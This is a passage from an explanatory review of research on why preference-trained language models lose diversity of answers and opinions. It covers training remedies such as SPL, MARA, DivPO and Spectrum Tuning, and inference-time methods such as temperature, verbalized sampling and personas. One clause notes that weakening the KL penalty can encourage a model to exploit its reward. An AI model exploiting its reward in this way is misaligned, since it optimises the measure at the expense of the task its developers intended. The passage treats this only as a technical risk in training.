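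To test SPL, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on HH-RLHF with β fixed at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. They compared it with ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. SPL offered a better trade-off in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and in six it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. The preference data and starting model were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the objective causes some of the loss of diversity.

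One experiment came closer to measuring variety of opinion. Each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated how far each response agreed with the statement on a four-point scale. With α at 0.2, the ratings for the median statement were more spread out than under ordinary DPO. But in the table above, the majority reply has 99.9 percent of the probability at that setting, so the wider spread is still far from proportional representation. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of opinion. GPT-4o-mini scored one high-temperature DPO response as strong agreement although much of it was unrelated word fragments.

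SPL's drawback was clearest in mathematics. The researchers trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | SPL with α = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 24.3% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
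| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Raising α by a tenth lowered scores by ten points on first attempts at easy problems and raised them by ten points on hard problems with many attempts. DPO would be better for someone who wants one reliable answer. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best with α between the standard setting and 1, because quality deteriorated as α rose further. Developers can therefore reduce majority amplification with a moderate loss of performance, but on this evidence they can't remove it without making answers noticeably worse.

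### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues reached nearly the same remedy by asking which term, added to the reward, would make a model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. Their method, preference matching, adds −log π(y) to the reward of each response. The average of that term is the entropy, so the objective is the same as SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. At the optimum, each response has a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is how often the Bradley–Terry model predicts people would choose it. To avoid rewarding nonsense, the version for language models applies only to responses that resemble natural language.

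They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with PPO and measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model.

| Model | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The reductions of about 29 and 41 percent are in the direction the theory predicts, but most of the mismatch remained after the training target changed. Preference matching is designed to minimize almost exactly this divergence, and a perfect optimizer with no other restrictions would bring it to zero. With two answers and an 80/20 split, a model that always gave the majority answer would have a divergence of only 0.22. Divergences for whole texts can be much larger, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but neither model came close to a match.

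Matching a reward model is also different from matching people. In the earlier example with three replies about the brother in prison, a perfectly matched model would recommend the lie in 12 percent of samples, although no annotator ranked it first. Preference matching removes the bias that the KL penalty adds, but not any distortion from merging the annotators' choices.

### Raising the reward of good but unlikely answers

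Many developers have tried simpler changes to the KL penalty. *SAGE* lists several from work on reasoning models: dropping the penalty, reversing it, replacing it with another divergence, or changing its strength during training. These changes can help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts, but weakening the link to the reference model often makes training unstable, encourages the model to exploit the reward, or lowers first-attempt accuracy. Li and colleagues still consider the choice of divergence a neglected remedy, but reversing the KL penalty doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded answers.

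GX-Chen and colleagues address that ratio by changing the reward. Their method is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which processes each batch of sampled answers in three steps:

1. It applies a threshold τ and treats every answer that scores at least τ as good.
2. It finds the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model and uses it as the "anchor", z.
3. It replaces the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β · log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], and leaves the other rewards alone.

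Good answers get a larger bonus the less likely they are under the reference model. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus cancels the differences between their probabilities under that model, so every good answer has the same target probability.

In the earlier mathematics example, ordinary training left the familiar method 500 times as common as the unusual one. MARA adds β · log 500, or about 0.62 when β is 0.1, to the reward for the unusual method, so the target becomes an even split between the two.

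An even split is the right target when any correct method will do. For the question about the brother, though, MARA would turn an 80/20 division among annotators into 50/50 if both replies cleared the threshold. If the minority reply fell below the threshold, MARA would do nothing to raise its probability. This could easily happen, because on tasks without checkable answers the researchers set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, and an accurate reward model scores the minority reply 1.39 points lower. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a view that people can express acceptably in a hundred ways would get far more probability than one with only ten acceptable wordings.

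GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality in language models, on tasks with and without checkable answers, and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with both forward and reverse KL, which supports their claim that the shape of the target distribution matters more than the direction of the KL penalty. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary chat, because standard training had hardly reduced the diversity of their chat model, Qwen3-1.7B.

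### Choosing rare answers as the preferred ones

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss but changed how the training pairs are selected. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead uses the rarest answer near the top of the reward range as the chosen answer and the most common answer near the bottom as the rejected one. A parameter, ρ, sets how much of the range counts as near the top or bottom. The researchers measured rarity by the answer's probability under the model, the frequency of its words, or a judgment from another language model.

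They first tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that named more than a tenth of its invented people Astrid. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted answers, averaged over first names, birthplaces and jobs. Each model produced 10,000 answers.

| Training | Diversity | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
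| DPO on newly sampled pairs | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO on newly sampled pairs, rarity by word frequency | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The original model produced about 1,390 different first names, the DPO model 1,160 and the DivPO model 5,190. A separate reward model rated the quality of all three about the same.

On a task that asked for five keywords for a story, DivPO with ρ at 30 percent produced keywords that were 74.6 percent more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4 percent lower on quality. Full stories written from the keywords were also more varied, but the original Llama model wrote them, so this result doesn't show that DivPO teaches a model to write more varied prose.

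Both methods used the same loss, and DivPO used a β of 0.1, a common setting for DPO. A standard preference objective can therefore increase variety if the pairs favour it. The result is much weaker evidence that typicality bias was the original cause. When DivPO measures rarity by the model's own probabilities, it favours unlikely text by design. In the typicality formula, this is a negative bias, which lowers the exponent γ and flattens the distribution regardless of what made it narrow. The task of inventing people also used a simple rule to check the format, not annotators.

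DivPO's usefulness for moral questions depends on how it measures rarity and on the value of ρ. Suppose a model writes 16 replies about the brother in prison, 13 recommending the truth and three recommending the lie. Their rewards span four points, so with ρ at 30 percent the chosen reply must score within 1.2 points of the best. If the reward reflects an 80/20 split and every lie scores at least 1.39 points below the best reply, no lie qualifies, and DivPO picks the most unusual reply that recommends the truth. With ρ at 40 percent, the limit is 1.6 points and a lie could qualify, but if DivPO measures rarity by word frequency, it might still choose an honest reply with more unusual vocabulary. The DivPO experiments covered only invented people and stories.

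### Fine-tuning on a population's answers

Another option is to train the model directly on the answers of the people it should resemble. Skobelev and colleagues (September 2026) did this with four small instruction-tuned models and measured the results with a collision ratio, which is the probability that two independent model answers to the same question match, divided by the same probability for people. If people split 80/20 on a question, two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the model splits 98/2, its probability is about 0.96, which gives a ratio of 1.41. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

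Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it, gemma-3-4b-it, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B on answers from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the multinational World Values Survey. The prompts described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed options. Once the training set exceeded about 3,000 answers, the median ratio was within 10 percent of 1 in all twelve combinations of model and survey, even for the three models that had started between 1.6 and 2.9.

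Very small training sets could reduce diversity further. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to the human level, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 early in training before recovering. One reason to expect too many collisions is that the proportions in small samples vary by chance. If a model exactly copied the proportions in ten random answers from an 80/20 population, its expected collision probability would be 0.71, compared with 0.68 for the population. With 100 answers, the excess almost disappears.

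A ratio of 1 does not mean that the model gives each answer in the right proportion. A model that reversed the human split, giving the majority answer in 20 percent of samples and the minority answer in 80 percent, would also have a ratio of exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's, so a close match between the distributions guarantees a ratio close to 1.

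The title of Skobelev and colleagues' paper says that fine-tuning fixes mode collapse, and their experiments support this for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in which each training example is one person's answer. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the population does. Preference training uses a different loss with a different optimum. Given unlimited data from a population split 80/20 between two answers, SFT would converge on 80/20, whereas DPO with a β of 0.1 and a reference model split evenly between the answers would converge on 99.9999 percent for the majority answer. Skobelev and colleagues didn't apply preference training afterwards, so developers can't assume that the restored variety would survive it.

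### Separate rewards for separate groups

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al.) fits a reward for each group and maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. This changes whose preferences count, but its effect on variety depends on which answers are available.

Suppose one group gives the truth a reward of 1 and the lie a reward of 0, and another group does the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy for the worst-off group gives each reply half the time, even if the groups make up 80 and 20 percent of the population. Now suppose the model can also change the subject, which both groups reward at 0.6. That is more than the 0.5 each group gets from the even split, so the fairest policy by this standard is to give everyone the same compromise every time.

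Xiao and colleagues mention a related approach that trains a model with several rewards at once so that it can serve users with different preferences. The resulting model can give different users different answers, which is called steerable pluralism, while still giving each user the same answer every time. Neither approach provides much evidence about how far merged rewards cause diversity collapse, because the objective can concentrate probability on one answer no matter how many rewards it includes.

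### Training on many distributions

Skobelev and colleagues trained a separate model for each survey. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to match distributions in general, including ones not seen in training. They collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as survey responses, poems in a given form and draws from a numerical distribution. Each training sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by a shuffled list of examples. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has only the description, so the best prediction spreads probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier examples to infer whose opinions or which distribution to match.

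The researchers trained base models and compared them with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero is a perfect match) between the models' answers and people's answers on GlobalOQA, a collection of opinion questions from international surveys. The training data included none of these questions.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
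|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three model families, models trained with Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They also put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid options, compared with about 50 percent for the base models. On 22 tasks with checkable answers, 100 samples from the Gemma model contained an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 from its instruction-tuned version.

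Variations on the method are more useful for identifying causes. When Sorensen and colleagues trained on the same number of sequences in the same format, but drew them from tasks that test knowledge and ability, the average divergence over all datasets rose from 0.086 to 0.111. The kind of data therefore matters even when the loss is the same. The unusual format mattered less for matching distributions. A version that learned only from the first output, much like ordinary SFT, reached 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the full method.

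Another version started from the instruction-tuned weights. Those models averaged 0.228 before Spectrum Tuning and 0.069 after it, the same as models that started from base weights. The earlier training had evidently not destroyed the information needed to represent a range of answers. This agrees with the finding that post-trained Qwen and Olmo models could often state public opinion accurately even though their own answers were unrepresentative.

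Spectrum-tuned models were less useful than instruction-tuned ones for general tasks. They usually scored lower on standard tests, at about the level of base models, and they often failed to follow precise requests, such as one for a five-word answer. People judged responses to two sets of open-ended prompts, and on one set the spectrum-tuned Gemma model produced no more usable variety than a base model with a few examples in its prompt. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that producing good single answers conflicts so much with producing good distributions of answers that developers will need a separate model for each.

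Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, ran a smaller and less favourable test, training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give each option in Pew opinion questions a probability that matched the share of respondents who chose it. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 over the whole dataset before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Training on one topic, such as politics, usually improved the match on others, such as trust in institutions.

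But the trained model became less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in nearly all of the 15 subjects shown. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the letters A, B and C made the model less certain about those letters in other tasks. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on MMLU but worse at creative writing. It cut off about one story in three and repeated stories about a girl in a village more often than before. Its jokes were more varied than the original model's, but it told the first half of a joke without the punchline. On unseen *Family Feud* questions, its answers still differed from people's by an average of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that matching open-ended answers is much harder than matching survey options.

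### Rewarding several views in one answer

Under Overton pluralism, a model may concentrate on one kind of answer as long as that answer represents the reasonable views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) therefore kept the usual single reward, KL penalty and GRPO, but changed what the reward measures.

The training data pair each situation with a reference list of at least five perspectives. The model writes its own list and a summary, and a sentence-comparison network matches the model's list one to one with the reference list. If the reference list has six perspectives and the answer matches three, the answer's coverage is one half. The reward adds the coverage, the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another, and a small bonus for correct format. One-to-one matching prevents an answer from earning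 credit more than once by rewording the same point.

A separate NLI model scored how well answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct covered different perspectives. The average score was 16.6 when the prompt did not explicitly ask for several perspectives, 27.2 when it did, and 46.7 after training without such a request. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 24.1 with the explicit prompt and 43.9 after training. Reward optimization therefore doesn't have to favour one-sided answers if the reward depends on breadth.

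The gain may partly reflect practice with this dataset's way of dividing up a question, since the training and test lists come from the same source. Fu and colleagues also report good results on the Overton benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which makes it less likely that practice explains the whole gain. A more basic concern is that a language model wrote the reference perspectives and people then reviewed them. A view that language model never proposed can't earn any reward, however many people hold it. Because the reward does not depend on how answers to the same prompt differ, a perfectly trained model could also give the same well-balanced list every time.

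### Noise, unwanted views and the choice of population

Amplifying the majority filters out annotators' mistakes, and proportional representation would bring them back. If 10 percent of annotators misread a factual question, a model that matched the proportions of annotators' answers would answer it wrongly in one sample out of ten. Slocum and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may be why quality fell at high values of α.

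Developers also remove some views on purpose. If 3 percent of annotators prefer a reply that helps with a dangerous request, a model that matched annotators' preferences exactly would give that help in 3 percent of samples. Sorensen and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to base models, and ask whether companies can offer models that represent many perspectives while maintaining safety constraints. A developer could use strong amplification for facts and safety and weak amplification for contested moral questions, but SPL and preference matching, as tested, use the same coefficients for every prompt. Someone would also have to decide how to classify each question, and people disagree about that too.

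Choosing the population is just as difficult. Training with SPL on HH-RLHF moves a model towards the people who annotated that dataset, and Jo's model moves towards a panel of Americans. If 80 percent of people in one country would tell the mother the truth and 30 percent would in another, giving the countries equal weight produces a target of 55 percent, which matches neither country. Skobelev and colleagues partly avoid this problem by naming a demographic group in each prompt, but an assistant would then need to know which group to represent, and most people who ask for advice about a dying mother do not specify one.

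Annotators can also prefer a reply without sharing its view. An annotator who would lie to the mother may still choose the honest reply because it is kinder or better written. Survey answers record opinions more directly, which is one reason the best evidence that training can restore human proportions of views comes from SFT on surveys.

The table sets out how much of each proposed cause developers can currently remove. "Strength of evidence" refers to the remedy's effect on variety.

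| Cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small β amplifies the majority | SPL; preference matching | Moderate, from controlled comparisons on models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters | Lower first-attempt accuracy; no close match to annotators' proportions |
| Reference model favours some equally good answers | MARA | Moderate, with an exact derivation and reported gains on several tasks | Equal shares instead of human ones; replies below the threshold get no help |
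| Annotators prefer typical text | DivPO | Good that different pairs restore variety on Llama-3.1-8B; weak that typicality bias caused the loss | No training run on corrected human preferences; no test on moral questions |
| Fine-tuning data too narrow | SFT on a population's answers; Spectrum Tuning | Good for short answers, on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters | Weaker general ability in some cases; unknown effect of later preference training |
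| One reward merges groups that disagree | A separate reward for each group | Weak | Training may settle on a single compromise |
| Reward ignores the range of views in an answer | Reinforcement learning for Overton pluralism | Moderate for coverage within one answer, on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters | Machine-written reference views; no incentive for variety between answers |
| Errors in the learned reward | Stronger penalties such as χPO's | Weak for variety, though good for quality | Common minority views can still disappear |

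## Whether sampling and prompting bring the variety back

Most people who use an assistant can't retrain it, but they can change the prompt and sometimes how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Neither changes the model's weights, so any added variety must come from what the model can already produce or from material in the prompt.

### Temperature and filters

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token a probability of coming next. Sampling at temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.

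A high temperature does not exactly reverse the effect of a small β, because temperature acts on one token at a time, while β acts on whole answers, raising the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. Suppose the first word of a reply about the brother in prison commits the model to honesty in 60 percent of samples and to mercy in 40 percent. A merciful reply always continues in the same way. An honest reply continues with its usual text 70 percent of the time, and otherwise with one of 30 rarer wordings that have a 1 percent chance each. The table compares flattening each token's distribution at a temperature of 2 with raising the probability of each whole reply to the power 1/2.

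| Reply | Original | Each token flattened | Whole replies reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual honest reply | 42% | 12% | 18% |
| 30 rarer honest replies, together | 18% | 43% | 64% |
| Merciful reply | 40% | 45% | 18% |

Flattening each token's probability distribution makes the merciful reply nearly four times as common as the usual honest one, although it started slightly less common. The honest reply loses probability at the second step, where it has 30 alternatives and the merciful reply has none. Reweighting whole replies keeps them in their original order. Slocum and colleagues count this as an important advantage of soft preference learning, in which the ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole answers. But neither operation brings the balance between the two views closer to any human proportion. Reweighting whole replies even raises the honest share from 60 to 82 percent, because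 the model has more ways to word an honest reply.

High temperatures also produce nonsense. Suppose that at every step, ten sensible tokens share 99.9 percent of the probability equally, and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the nonsensical share to 4.9 percent. The chance that a 60-token reply contains no nonsense then falls from 94 percent to about 5 percent.

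Slocum and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.4 on their DPO-trained Mistral-7B model, which had been writing repetitive stories about doctors. One of the two resulting stories they print is readable and concerns a Dr. Amari and her sister. In the other, Dr. Amelia "felded" her sibling's hand, and the text soon breaks down into non-words and scraps of computer code. Soft preference learning at a whole-answer temperature of 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. Reweighting whole answers can't explain that advantage by itself, because it gives the same results as flattening tokens in the 60-token example, where every step has the same probabilities. The training itself probably helped to keep the text sensible.

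Usable sampling temperatures are too low to undo strong majority amplification. With a β of 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes odds of about a million to one. If a single token decides which view the reply takes, a temperature of 1.4 still leaves odds of about 20,000 to one. Restoring the 80/20 split would take a temperature of 10, at which 99.6 percent of the tokens in the example would be nonsensical.

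Filters such as min-p can remove the nonsense. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's, and samples from the rest. With the fraction set at one tenth, it would remove all 10,000 nonsensical tokens. But it can also remove a minority view. If the first word of the honest reply has a probability of 92 percent and that of the merciful reply has 8 percent, the cutoff is 9.2 percent. A filter applied before the temperature therefore discards the merciful reply, and raising the temperature afterwards cannot restore it.

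Russo and colleagues tested their ten models on the Reddit moral dilemmas at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1. The average gap between the models' and people's share of "acceptable" verdicts fell from 35 percentage points at temperature 0 to 29 at temperature 1, so most of it remained.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked Phi-3, a small open model, to answer World Values Survey questions as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the normalized variance of its answers only from 0.068 to 0.078. The answers were less varied than people's at every setting, and more of them were invalid at higher temperatures. *Sample What You Say* (2026) explains that such changes have a limited effect because the error is in the model's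 probabilities, and a new rule for sampling from them can correct only part of it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend a prompt that tells the model to write five possible responses, attach a numeric probability to each, and sample them at random from the full distribution. Another version asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. A person can read all five, or a program can pick one at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

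Zhang and colleagues argue that the method works because different prompts collapse to different modes. A fully collapsed model asked for a joke about coffee gives the most likely joke. If the prompt asks for five jokes, the model gives the most likely list of five, which is unlikely to repeat one joke five times because few lists in its training data do. If the prompt also asks for probabilities, they argue, the most likely output is a list that approximates the range of answers the model learned in pretraining. One sample then contains varied answers, so the variety no longer has to come from differences between samples.

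This explains why the list is varied better than it explains why the proportions should be right. Suppose a collapsed assistant always returns the same list of replies about the brother, with the same probabilities: tell the truth (0.7), lie (0.2) or change the subject (0.1). Picking uniformly at random gives each reply a third of the time, which matches the base model only if it finds all three equally likely. Picking by the stated probabilities gives 70, 20 and 10 percent, which matches only if those numbers are accurate. Repeating the request wouldn't produce any replies outside the list.

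On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as asking directly, in tests on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Human annotators also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and their ratings help separate the effect of asking for probabilities from the effect of asking for a list.

| Task | Direct request | List without probabilities | Verbalized sampling |
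|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list produced nearly all of the gain in diversity. For poems and stories, most of the gain appeared only when the prompt asked for probabilities. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The standard version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in the larger models.

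The best evidence about recovery comes from Tulu 3 70B, because its base model and intermediate checkpoints are public. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4 percent. After DPO, the score was 10.8 percent with a direct request and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues describe this as recovering 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity, which is the verbalized sampling score divided by the base model's score. The prompt restored about 20 of the roughly 35 points that training had removed, or 56 percent. The score measures only how different the poems are from each other, so it can't show whether they are the kinds of poem the base model would have written.

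A test on US states measured proportions more directly. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a probability for naming each state, and the averages over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text (KL divergence of 0.12). When asked just to name a state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

### What a stated probability means

The close match on US states has at least two possible explanations. The model may be reproducing a distribution it learned in pretraining but no longer samples from, or it may be estimating the frequencies from the facts that California and Texas have many people and appear often in writing. RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which Anthropic has not published.

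Opinion surveys can distinguish between these explanations, because a faithful report of the base model's distribution would be exactly as far from public opinion as the base model's samples are. In tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, post-trained Qwen3 14B and Olmo 3 32B stated percentages that were closer to the public's answers than their base models' samples were, so those two models must have used some knowledge of what people think. The percentages stated by Olmo 3 7B were much further from the public's answers than its base model's samples were, so they look more like poor guesses.

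Newer and larger models still give too little variety when sampled. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks. Averaged over nine tasks, the standard deviation of the answers was 0.53 times the human figure for Claude Opus 5, 0.63 for GPT 5.6 Sol and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Centaur-70B, trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 0.93. Several tasks asked for a prediction about one particular person, and good predictions vary less than people do.

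*Sample What You Say* and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) both report that models can describe a probability distribution but fail to sample from it. When asked for one random whole number, aligned models strongly prefer 7, even though they can state that every number should be equally likely. The probabilities a model states are therefore poor predictors of its own behaviour. For example, an assistant may give the merciful lie a probability of 20 percent but recommend it to almost nobody who asks for advice. Verbalized sampling can avoid this problem if a program makes the random choice, because the model then only has to describe the distribution.

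Different models may still describe very different distributions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probability that a given traveller would choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's five most likely airports settled quickly over repeated requests. But Llama models of different sizes named the same five in fewer than 13 percent of cases, and changing the model affected the distributions more than changing the prompt did. The consistency of a model's numbers is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. The disagreement could mean either that each model is reporting its own pretraining distribution or that each is making its own stable guess.

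A better test would use moral questions on which the base model and the public disagree. Suppose the base model recommends telling the truth in 80 percent of samples, but 40 percent of people would tell it. A stated figure near 80 percent would suggest that the figure reflects the base model's distribution, while one near 40 percent would suggest that it reflects knowledge of public opinion.

### Changing the language of reasoning

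Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, made a model's answers more varied by changing the language it reasons in. They began its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in another language, then instructed it to give its final answer in English. With 15 samples per question, 28.6 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers to open-ended questions were distinct when it reasoned in English. This rose to an average of 36.0 percent for the other 14 languages, 41.3 percent for Hebrew and 43.7 percent when each sample used a different language. Ratings of answer quality fell by only one or two points out of 100 on average.

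They also asked the models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and measured the entropy of each model's answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | English reasoning | Temperature raised to 1.0 | Request for novel answers | Question translated | Reasoning in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
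| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Reasoning in several languages gave the highest entropy for three of the four models. For Qwen3-32B, simply asking for novel answers gave higher entropy. Multilingual reasoning adds no outside opinions, so the additional answers came from the models themselves. But Xu and Zhang didn't test base models, so it is unclear whether preference training had suppressed those answers or whether reasoning in English had always made them rare.

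Higher entropy also doesn't necessarily bring a model's distribution of answers closer to people's. If 90 percent of people choose one of two options, a model that chooses each half the time has maximum entropy but is off by 40 percentage points.

### Personas

A persona prompt asks the model to answer as someone in particular. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compared persona prompts with other methods on 100 questions from real users about subjects such as religion, gender politics and the ethics of AI. Seven chat models answered each question 20 times. Another model then extracted every separate opinion from the answers, and Yao measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning.

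A single sentence naming an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced a large increase in variety in all seven models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase variety further and sometimes reduced it. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect, as did an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. The occupation increased variety about 2.5 times as much as assigning the model a personality type, which was the best of the other simple methods.

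Asking the same simulated person for further thoughts also helped, as did having five simulated people hold a discussion. After Yao corrected for sampling noise, about half of the kinds of opinion that each method produced were missing from the other.

Williams and colleagues found that persona prompts made Phi-3's answers less varied than they were with no persona. This need not contradict Yao's finding on personas, because Yao pooled the answers of 20 different people, while Williams and colleagues looked at repeated answers from one simulated group. A persona can make each simulated conservative more predictable and still increase the differences between a conservative, a teacher and a nurse. In that case, the variety between groups comes from reducing each group to a stereotype.

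Some opinions tend to occur together in real populations, and personas reproduce these patterns badly. Williams and colleagues calculated how the average answers to each pair of questions varied together across the ten groups. The correlation between the simulated and real patterns was only 0.16, compared with almost 1 between two random halves of the survey data. A simulated population could therefore contain the right numbers of religious people and of people who would lie to a dying mother, but the wrong number of religious people who would do so.

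Personas have not helped with moral verdicts. Russo and colleagues gave models an age and gender that forum users had disclosed, and the gap between the models' verdicts and human ones was 29 points. Profiles inferred from users' other Reddit activity reduced the gap to 27 points, but the GPT models did slightly better with no persona.

### Methods that import human views

Some methods match people better because they give the model information about people. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) trains six copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, each on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. Each of these community models writes a comment on a question, and a larger model can then summarize all the comments in one response or choose the one that best fits a requested perspective.

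To match a population, the larger model calculates the probability of each possible answer once per comment, and the system averages these probabilities using a weight for each community. If the model favours the truth with a probability of 0.9 given one comment and 0.2 given another, equal weights produce an average of 0.55. Much of the variety comes from the training texts and from whoever chooses the weights.

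On MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions each, the system's average distance from the target was 16.1 percent lower than the strongest alternative's. But the target for every ambiguous scenario was an even split, which did not come from the dataset's human respondents. The result shows that the models became less certain about ambiguous scenarios, but it does not show that they matched people's actual disagreement.

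Russo and colleagues' proposed method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, uses human data more directly. They count how often each of 60 values, such as honesty or care, appears in the explanations that Reddit users gave for their verdicts. They then estimate a distribution of values for each topic, such as family, keeping it fairly close to the overall frequencies. For each human verdict on a dilemma, they draw a small set of values from the topic's distribution, with a weight for each, and tell the model to judge the dilemma with those values in mind. One prompt about the brother might stress honesty and respect, and the next might stress compassion and harmony.

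The average gap between the verdicts of a panel of all ten models and those of people was 22 points. The method reduced it to 8 points, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3 percent improvement. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Since the average was 8, the gap must have been larger on some dilemmas where people agreed more, which suggests that the method can add disagreement where people have little. The ten most common values made up 51.3 percent of all the values the models mentioned, down from 81.6 percent.

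Profiles based on Moral Foundations Theory, which has only six broad categories, brought no improvement, so the benefit depends on the detail in the human data, not merely on mentioning a moral value in the prompt. However, the profiles came from explanations in the same dataset that supplied the target verdicts. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of a community's values, but it can't show that they recovered views training had suppressed. The next table sorts the methods by what they add.

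| Method | What it adds when the model answers | Human data from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and min-p | Nothing | None |
| Verbalized sampling | A request for several answers with probabilities | None |
| Reasoning in several languages | A translated opening phrase | None |
| Personas | Descriptions of people | The mix of people, if it follows a real population |
| *Modular Pluralism* | Comments from community-trained models | Community texts and weights |
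| Dynamic Moral Profiling | Sets of values | Explanations from the forum that supplied the target |

### Whether the variety survives training

Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned models retain significant inherent diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the learned weights, which seems to imply that nothing done at inference can fix it. These conclusions can be reconciled because a model's weights determine a separate distribution of answers for every prompt. Training can make a model's answers to "Should I tell her?" almost identical but leave it able to list several answers when the user changes the prompt to request them.

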